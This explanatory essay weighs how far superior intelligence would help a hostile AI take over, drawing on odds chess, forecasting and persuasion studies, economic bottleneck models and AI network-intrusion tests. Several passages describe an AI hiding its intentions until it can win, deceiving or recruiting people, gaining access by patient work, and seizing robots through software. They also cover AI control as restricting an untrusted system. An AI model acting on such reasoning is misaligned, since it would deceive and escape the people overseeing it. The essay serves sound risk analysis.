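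Felten used chess to question Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like chess, an exponential increase in a machine's intelligence brings only a linear improvement in its ability to design the next one. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly. Felten found this plausible but said nobody can know for sure. He argued that people who predict an explosion need to explain why machine design would be different from chess.

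Whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on the scale used. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so if doubling computing power always adds about 46 points, as it did on average in Joshi's test, it always multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.3. In the ratio formula for contests, this means using computing power as a side's strength and setting *m* at about 0.4. A side with ten times its rival's computing power would win about 71% of the time, and it would need about 400 times its rival's to win 91%. Extra computation therefore keeps improving the odds, but a side needs an enormous lead to become a strong favourite. The gains must also stop somewhere, since no engine can play better than perfectly, and the many draws in correspondence chess suggest that it may be close to that point.

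### Too few pieces to work with

Part of titotal's conclusion still holds with better engines. A king alone can't give checkmate, so an engine with only a king can never win, however well it plays. Skill loses much of its value even before the engine is down to its king. One commenter on the LessWrong data, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, lost several times to the bot without a queen, but won after about nine games against a bot missing both bishops and both knights.

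Their explanation was that superhuman search helps much more when there are many moves to search. After some trades, Leela might have only a king and a rook left to face a king, a rook, two knights and a bishop. It then has so few moves that even a beginner can check each one for danger. With 30 moves available each turn, there are 27,000 ways for the engine to play its next three moves, before counting the opponent's replies. With five available, there are only 125. An engine can find a trap that a human would never see among 27,000 sequences, but it loses that advantage when there are few enough sequences for the human to check them all.

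If this is right, the number of pieces matters as well as their total value. The commenter expected to lose to a bot missing its queen and a rook. By Leela Chess Zero's values, that is a slightly bigger handicap than missing both bishops and both knights (13.6 points against 13), but it leaves the bot with five pieces instead of three, not counting the king and pawns. The commenter was only guessing, but Kaufman has similarly noticed that Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, though the two handicaps are worth almost the same. He adds that a network trained to play without both rooks might change this.

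Tools in chess therefore complement skill, because each piece gives a strong player more combinations to exploit. For an AI with a large cognitive advantage, access to many different kinds of action might matter more than the amount of any one resource. It would also make sense for humans to restrict what a suspect AI can do rather than try to out-think it, just as a player who is ahead in material trades pieces.

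AI control researchers hope to get useful work out of AI systems they don't trust while limiting what those systems can do. The LessWrong post presents odds chess as a tiny analogue of this plan, but its author doubts that people would stick to the limits. When an AI fails to solve a problem, the author expects them to make it cleverer and give it more tools, much like returning its missing chess pieces, even as it looks increasingly able to escape.

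### From the board to a real conflict

A real conflict differs from chess in some ways that favour the cleverer side. As titotal says, the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies. A chess player can see every enemy piece and knows when the game has started, but a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, commenters on titotal's article expect. A chess engine also has to wait for its opponent to move, however fast it thinks, and it can gain material only by promoting pawns. An AI that started with very little could earn, steal or borrow more.

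Another of titotal's commenters points to strategy video games, where designers often give computer opponents large resource advantages at the harder settings, and human players, who are the cleverer side, reliably beat them anyway. This suggests that skill can make up for a large shortage of resources when a game allows players to build and expand, although the human players can also restart after every defeat.

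Other differences help the side with more resources. The AI's shortage could be far worse than a missing queen. titotal suggests that a hostile AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity and computers. Even the Leela bots depend on Kaufman to restart them after a power cut, and one of the draws in Jerusalem happened because a computer crashed.

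Chance and alliances could help either side in a real conflict. Bad weather or a broken part can ruin the more skilled side's plans, which doesn't happen in chess. People, unlike chess pieces, can also change sides, so an AI might recruit some of them. Humans might also have other AI systems on their side. According to titotal, a less intelligent system that cooperates with humans might beat a far more intelligent rogue one, because it could draw on their resources.

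Outside chess, either side could also avoid the contest. A bot without a queen has to start from a losing position, but an AI in a hopeless position could cooperate with humans and wait for a better one. Humans could decline to build or run a system they didn't trust. They may also have an easier task if they only need a stalemate rather than a win. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players found draws fairly easy to get because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves when it was still far behind.

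The Leela bots are good at exploiting human mistakes partly because they had so much practice. Their networks trained on hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of human players, and by December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games online, which helped the developers see which changes worked. An AI could not rehearse a takeover against real humans this way, because a single failed attempt might expose it. But it could practise some of the skills it would need, such as programming and negotiation, during its ordinary work.

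## Limits to prediction and persuasion

Chess engines can look many moves ahead because the rules fix where each move leads. An AI trying to take over the world would have to foresee things with no such rules, like elections, stock prices and whether an engineer will agree to help. If no AI could forecast or persuade much better than the best human professionals, a large cognitive advantage would help little with these tasks.

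### A coin that nobody can beat

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Forecasters often measure their errors with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of heads is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, their average score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

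Someone who thinks the coin is fair has an average error of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and so does someone who says 90%. Both have 0.04 of headroom, which is the error they could remove by learning the bias. The other 0.21 is *irreducible error*, which remains however well anyone reasons because the bias doesn't determine how the next flip will land.

Getting close to the limit doesn't take exceptional intelligence either. A child who counts the heads in 100 flips will typically estimate the coin's bias to within five percentage points, which gives a score of about 0.212.

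Error is irreducible only for a given set of data. A coin flip might become quite predictable if a camera filmed the coin leaving the thumb. So a reasoner who has reached the limit of prediction can sometimes predict better by measuring something new, but not by thinking harder about the old measurements.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at *e* and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is

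*e* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If errors in temperature double every two days and a forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 degrees, thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees allow six doublings, or 12 days of useful forecasts. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate would allow only about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so forecasts would be useful for about 32 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

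The economics writer Noah Smith points out on the blog Noahpinion that this happens even in a universe where the present completely determines the future. Perfect reasoning can't make up for slightly wrong information about the starting point. For this reason, Grace guesses that AI won't predict the weather much further ahead than humans do.

Chaos limits long-range forecasts, but an agent that can keep correcting its course may not need them. A sailor who checks the wind every hour can cross an ocean without knowing next week's weather. Chaos would be a much bigger problem for an AI whose plan had to work the first time than for one that could adjust its plan from day to day.

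### Is the human level near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think humans already perform close to the limit in many important fields. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks need fast calculation. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole task.

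"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interest.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, made a broader claim in posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes. He thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, whereas many people imagine it as a tower that can always get taller. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepts that clever individuals aren't quite at the limit, and that machines have faster processing and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly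 get these benefits from external tools.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, explains why the limit might be so close. He says we know few facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In coding and mathematics, those gaps follow regular patterns and answers are fairly easy to check, so a better reasoner can work out a great deal. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where better reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts.

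Even if Chollet is right about the ball, a marginal improvement can matter a great deal. If a plan has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, a planner who gets 99% of steps right will succeed 37% of the time, while one who gets 98% right will succeed only 13% of the time.

Smith raises a different doubt, suggesting that there are "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain to each other but that AI could still use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language without much success, and then language models learned to write fluently anyway. If economies or political systems have similar regularities, AI could reduce some of the prediction error that looks irreducible to us.

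*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that some error is irreducible. But it argues that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level, or even to think there is one human level. The best forecaster in a village will lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. Methods improve too. In 1980 people might have taken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate records, and later researchers found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Evolution did not select our ancestors for accurate probability forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had ended up making the best possible ones.

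This is a good reason not to assume that today's best forecasts are the limit, but it doesn't show that much room for improvement is left. Forecasters of the 70% coin could keep setting records, with scores of 0.25, 0.22, 0.212 and 0.2101, without ever getting below 0.21. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room to improve, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

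The headroom above human performance probably differs from task to task. Grace sees little where humans are already close to a known optimum, as in extracting energy from fuel, or where better performance quickly becomes intractable, as in chaotic systems and some problems that computer scientists have proved to be hard. She expects a lot where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing a task twice as fast is twice as good, and also where people use inefficient methods. For example, she notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

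### Forecasters against machines

In 2025 the best human forecasters were still more accurate than language models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). If the trend in model scores continued, models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

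They did so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and half from databases of things like prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI. On the market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

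The comparison is indirect. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, under severe time pressure, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

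Good scores on the market questions should also be interpreted carefully, because forecasters could see a recent market price for each event. On ForecastBench's scale of 0 to 100, an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI. Without adjustment for difficulty, someone who knew the exact bias of the 70% coin would score only 54, so a low score can be the best possible. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying the market price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

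Metaculus runs a cleaner test by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
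|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, which is based on 99 shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring tournament, but only four did in the summer.

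Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore narrowly held so far, because AI systems have caught up with the best humans but haven't clearly passed them. If human experts are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' score should now stay close to zero. A continued rise at anything like the past year's rate would mean that the limit is higher. Scores have been near zero in only two tournaments, which is too few to tell.

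There is already some evidence of room to improve. Two forecasters who had the same information and made the best possible use of it would always give the same probability. In the spring tournament the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they won, so the teams must have disagreed fairly often. When two forecasts differ by *d*, averaging them gives a Brier score that is lower than the average of their separate scores by

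*d*²/4

If the bots forecast 40% and the Pros forecast 60%, averaging the two gives a Brier score 0.01 better than the teams' average score, which is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. The combined forecasts would probably beat either team's, and humans can combine them as easily as an AI can.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the bots' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. They don't seem to have caught up through deeper insight. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, a model can do analysis that would take de Neufville a week. Human forecasters often use judgment because they don't have time for the full analysis, and an AI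 needs fewer such shortcuts.

### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

Tournament questions are mostly about events that the forecaster can't influence. A strategist has to know what will happen *if* they act, and AI forecasters seem to be weaker at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander talked to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

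Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose people expect the economy to be bad if the opposition wins an election. This may be because the opposition would harm the economy, or because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad. Only the first possibility is a reason to vote against the opposition. To tell them apart, a forecaster can try to hold everything else constant, which might mean estimating a thousand combinations of ten variables. That would be unreasonable to ask of a human, but an AI would only need more computing power. Nobody has shown how well this method works. The institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

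Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, and AI then did so. This matters because humans in a contest with an AI would rely on such forecasts to know when to start defending themselves.

### Persuading people against their own interest

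Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction about persuasion to acts against a person's own interest because participants in most experiments are asked to do much less. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither result shows whether an AI could talk a technician into disabling a safety system.

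Larger experiments show that AI systems can change people's opinions, and that developers can make them better at it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%, so ordinary models were evidently not as persuasive as they could be. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

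An experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closer to the prediction. People earned money for correct quiz answers while either a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which could be wrong. They chose the suggested answer about 8 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human paid for success. People whom the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

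The people who were persuaded acted against their interest without knowing it. The experiment therefore tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only if the prediction covers deception. If it does, the result is evidence against the prediction, although the persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained negotiators or con artists, and the stakes were low. A hostile AI would be free to lie, so deception is the more relevant case.

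Irreducible error also applies less well to persuasion than to forecasting. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on who predicts it, but a person being persuaded can hang up, ask a friend or check a claim with another AI. The limit on persuasion depends on these defences as much as on the persuader's skill, and people can strengthen them.

Even if an AI were no better than a skilled human in any one conversation, it could hold a great many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help with something dangerous. A human recruiter who talks to ten people a week would need about two years to find one, while an AI that talked to 100,000 people would find 100. But the other 99,900 would have refused, and any of them might report the attempt. Talking to more people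 therefore helps much more when the request seems harmless.

### When the answer is in the data

Medical diagnosis shows that people can be far from the limit of prediction when the evidence does determine the answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

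Each case had a diagnosis that somebody could eventually establish, so most of the physicians' errors on the hard cases were avoidable in principle. The journal's cases cover many branches of medicine, and no generalist can know them all. A team of specialists would presumably have done better, and physicians who could consult MAI-DxO might have done about as well as it did. But reference materials were not enough to bring these physicians near the best achievable accuracy, since a doctor also has to work out which facts matter.

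Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. Smith mentions that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The answer did not depend on chance. We should therefore expect a cognitive advantage to help most in fields like mathematics, software and perhaps diagnosis, and less in forecasting wars and elections. In a contest, an AI could easily find flaws in its opponents' computer systems but be no better than a good analyst at predicting how those opponents will respond.

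### Small edges over many decisions

Even where nobody can predict much better than the best humans, a small edge can be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. Suppose a trader bets at even odds, wins 55% of the time and stakes 10% of their money on every bet. The logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per bet. That is only half a per cent, but after 1,000 bets the typical trader has about 150 times as much money as at the start. With a win rate of 51% and the stake reduced to a safer 2%, the typical gain after 1,000 bets is only 22%. The growth rate depends on roughly the square of the edge, so an edge five times as large makes money grow about 25 times as fast.

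*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting company that his system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If each bet increased the total by half a per cent on average, this would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day. A human with the same edge who found one good bet a week would need more than 40 years.

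This is compatible with Dominus's finding that no forecaster demonstrably beats the market on ForecastBench. Forecasters on the benchmark must answer every question, and on half of its market questions the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A trader can ignore those questions and bet only where the price looks wrong. Alexander was also more likely to meet founders whose systems had made money than those whose systems had lost it.

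Such growth can't continue indefinitely. Large bets move the price against the bettor, and other traders copy what works, as seems to have happened to the hedge funds that adopted AI early. The bettor also needs enough separate events to bet on. An AI could still make its first few million dollars this way, if it had an account and its owners let it keep the money.

Someone who makes many small decisions can absorb a few losses if the average result is good, but one failure can ruin a plan in which every step must succeed. If each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of failing for reasons that nobody can foresee, the plan works only 12% of the time, however intelligent the planner is. A good planner would look for a plan with fewer steps, or prepare a backup for each one. If each backup also has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the original step, each step's chance of failing falls to 1%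 and the plan works 82% of the time. But backups help only if the first failure doesn't alert anybody, and they require people, machines and money as well as good planning.

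## Physical means, experiments and permission

A plan has no effect until somebody or something carries it out. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduces the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon. He uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it runs out of planes. Similarly, when intelligence is plentiful, progress depends on whatever is still scarce.

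Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He lists five things that would hold it back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
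- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments slow down clinical trials and have held back nuclear power.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

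The human constraints matter most to an AI that respects them, which is the kind Amodei has in mind. A hostile AI would break the law whenever it could get away with it. The other four constraints apply to any AI, whatever its goals.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by designing a better particle accelerator or replacing an animal experiment with one on cells in a dish. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. Amodei might well agree, so the dispute is mainly about how long the bottlenecks will last. A limit that takes ten years to overcome hardly matters to the long-run future of medicine, but it could stop a takeover that has to succeed within months.

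### A ceiling on what thinking can do

Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a similar idea into a model of the economy in their Brookings Institution working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that has to happen in a particular place, however much thought it takes. Surgery and classroom teaching are in the physical sector. They assume that the two sectors are strong complements, so more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other.

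A simple version of the model shows what follows. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence, *K* the amount of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and *Y* the output:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*I* + 0.5/*K*)

With *K* fixed at 1, raising *I* from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.8, and raising *I* to 100 increases output only to 1.98. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2, because 0.5/*K* stays at 0.5.

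The height of the ceiling depends on how easily intelligence can replace capital. Nobody has measured this directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure from research on labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that figure and equal weights, the ceiling would be about 2.8. If the two inputs could replace each other more easily, there would be no ceiling at all. One formula of this kind is

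*Y* = (0.5√*I* + 0.5√*K*)²

With *K* still at 1, output is now 4.3 when *I* is 10 and about 30 when *I* is 100, and it keeps growing.

The ceiling is therefore an assumption, and the model can't prove that one exists. As evidence for it, Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computing power grew exponentially. In Denmark, AI chatbots saved the workers who used them only about 3% of their time. But those chatbots were much weaker than today's systems, and the economy would also respond slowly if firms hadn't yet learned to use the technology.

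Output also has no permanent ceiling if intelligence can help to build more capital. Suppose a side puts a tenth of its output into new capital every year and nothing wears out. If *I* and *K* both start at 1, its capital grows by 10% in the first year. With unlimited intelligence, output is always twice the capital, so capital grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years. That would be extremely fast for an economy, but humans would have plenty of time to notice.

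### The ceiling in a contest

The earlier contest examples multiplied skill by resources, so a side with enough skill could overcome any shortage. The saturation formula limits how far skill can make up for a shortage. Suppose humans have ten units of capital and one of intelligence, while a hostile AI has one unit of capital and ten of intelligence. Each side has a strength of 1.8, so with *m* = 1 they are evenly matched. Giving the AI unlimited intelligence raises its strength only to 2 and its chance of winning only to 52%.

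Humans in this example have too little intelligence to use most of their capital. If AI tools raise their intelligence to ten units, their strength rises to 10, and the AI's chance of winning falls to 17% even if its own intelligence is unlimited. The side with the factories therefore gains far more from decent tools than the other side gains from superior intelligence. This assumes that the humans can trust their tools and that the AI can't take over their factories.

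### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a research project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month and followed by a month of thinking, for a total of 20 months. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in just over ten months, and one that thinks a million times as fast would still need ten. To finish much sooner, an AI would have to get the same results from fewer experiments. If it chose them so well that four were enough, it would finish in about four months.

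Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much bottlenecks like this could slow AI-driven research. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and slow tasks hold back fast ones about as strongly as in the formula with a ceiling of 2. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the bottleneck multiplies the speed by 1.5, and spending the saved money on the remaining tasks multiplies it by 1.5 again.

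The limit rises a great deal if AI can also take over tasks that humans do now. In an example where machines start out doing half of all research tasks, it depends on how many of the humans' tasks AI takes over:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

An AI that can do nearly every task fairly well may therefore speed up research more than one that does a few tasks infinitely well. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is cognitive. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so he expects it to speed them up perhaps only modestly. He observes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him his whole life by hand. Yet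 economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

Amodei is more hopeful about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Amodei believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. He also stresses that AI would design experiments and direct the people or robots running them, as well as analyse the results.

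This is a good argument that biologists have missed valuable ideas, but it applies less well to weapons. A hostile AI would need particular things to work, so it couldn't just pursue whichever discoveries were easy. It would also probably lack the thousands of laboratories that test new ideas in biology.

### Geniuses without practice

An AI could also lack experience of the outside world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a data centre of geniuses cut off from the economy would learn little about most real tasks, even if it could automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The isolated AI would keep raising its scores on its own tests and wrongly appear to be approaching superintelligence.

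Reed's main reason is that people get good at things by practising them, and the internet contains very little practice material for most jobs. Programmers have posted enormous amounts of code, but negotiators and generals have mostly left descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training a chess engine on commentary without any games. A better learning method might need far fewer examples, but it still couldn't learn from work that was never recorded.

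The AI could try to create its own practice, but it would struggle to tell whether it was improving. Reed mentions that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a popular programming test. Simulations are also limited because nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until the customers see it. Reed spends weeks planning for the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about 12 hours to play, and finds that the plans have almost nothing to do with the game after five minutes.

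The odds-chess bots, which trained against imitation humans, are a partial counterexample. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so the outcome of every training game was known. An isolated AI has similarly clear feedback in mathematics and much of programming, but not when deciding which drone design would most help an army, one of Reed's examples.

A more serious objection is that the AI might learn on the job, as intelligent people do when they move to a new country. Reed doubts that researchers in a sealed data centre could develop a good enough way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems plausible but hardly certain, since a method that works well on many artificial problems might also work on real ones. In any case, AI companies sell their systems to customers whose work provides such problems, and Reed expects superintelligence to arrive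 that way, slowly and in public view.

### Mirrors and factories

Some knowledge exists only in the habits of the people who use it. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that manufacture advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including its employees. Each employee has a different set of small tricks and may not notice using them. Smith argues that if a blueprint or a few former employees could explain the process, China would have stolen the blueprint or hired the employees.

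Refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, is another example. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply, and Smith doesn't expect American or Japanese firms to match them quickly. An AI that seized a refinery or a mirror factory and drove out the staff would get the equipment but lose much of the knowledge. It would then have trouble making the chips it runs on.

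Smith thinks AI could eventually learn such skills. A company could record its workers with smart glasses and gloves, put sensors throughout the plant, and let an AI suggest hundreds of small changes to test. The AI's advantage would come from handling huge amounts of data quickly and wouldn't depend much on its raw intelligence. But the owners would have to give the AI access, the workers would have to wear the equipment, and the plant would have to run the tests, many of which would fail.

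Factories take time to build, too. Kording and Marinescu report that American businesses' capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. The price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months, so thinking is becoming cheaper much faster than the machines that could act on it.

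These are peacetime figures, and a society that wanted more robots could build them faster. Smith points out that people can produce more data centres and robots by reinvesting earnings, but can't quickly produce more people. Better batteries help, and a data centre the size of a football field can control a robot the size of an ant.

A hostile AI might not have to build robots, because it could take over existing ones. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. If so, an AI could gain physical means suddenly, and security engineers would have more influence over the outcome than factory managers. A million industrial robots would cost about $20 billion at present prices, but an attacker who could change their software would not have to buy them.

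### What people let an AI do

People decide much of what an AI has access to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a system's intelligence from its autonomy, its resources and the authority people delegate to it. When an AI can send money itself, instead of recommending a payment for somebody else to make, its mistakes and schemes take effect without anyone having a chance to object.

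Formal permission can be a misleading guide to what a system can do. A system may have passwords that let it do things its operators never meant to allow, or it may have no authority but advise a person who has it. A requirement for human approval helps only if the reviewers have enough information, skill and time, and can actually refuse. If an AI proposes 500 payments a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes over eight hours, and a reviewer with other work will soon approve most of them unread.

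Access also tends to change after a system goes into use. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may expand its role and that it may obtain more resources itself, so people need to keep enforcing the limits they set on the first day. A patient AI could get a lot of access by doing useful work and waiting for people to offer it more. But people can withdraw access, at least while they can still manage without the system.

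### Where the tools already exist

The tools for breaking into computer networks are digital, so an AI doesn't need a factory or a laboratory, and it can learn almost immediately whether something has worked. If physical bottlenecks are what limit the value of intelligence, a small improvement in AI could make a large difference in hacking.

Recent tests support this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AI systems attacking Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. In April 2026, a model beat a simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed.

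EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes don't prove that a model will always succeed, but a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

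The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were also switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them. The AI Security Institute had earlier cautioned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive software, and didn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, even though an alert could end the plan of an AI trying to stay hidden.

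Attacking a network without defenders is more like completing a task with a fixed goal than competing against an opponent. The results show that improved skill can let models consistently succeed at such a task where they consistently failed before, but they do not show how the models would do against people who respond. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

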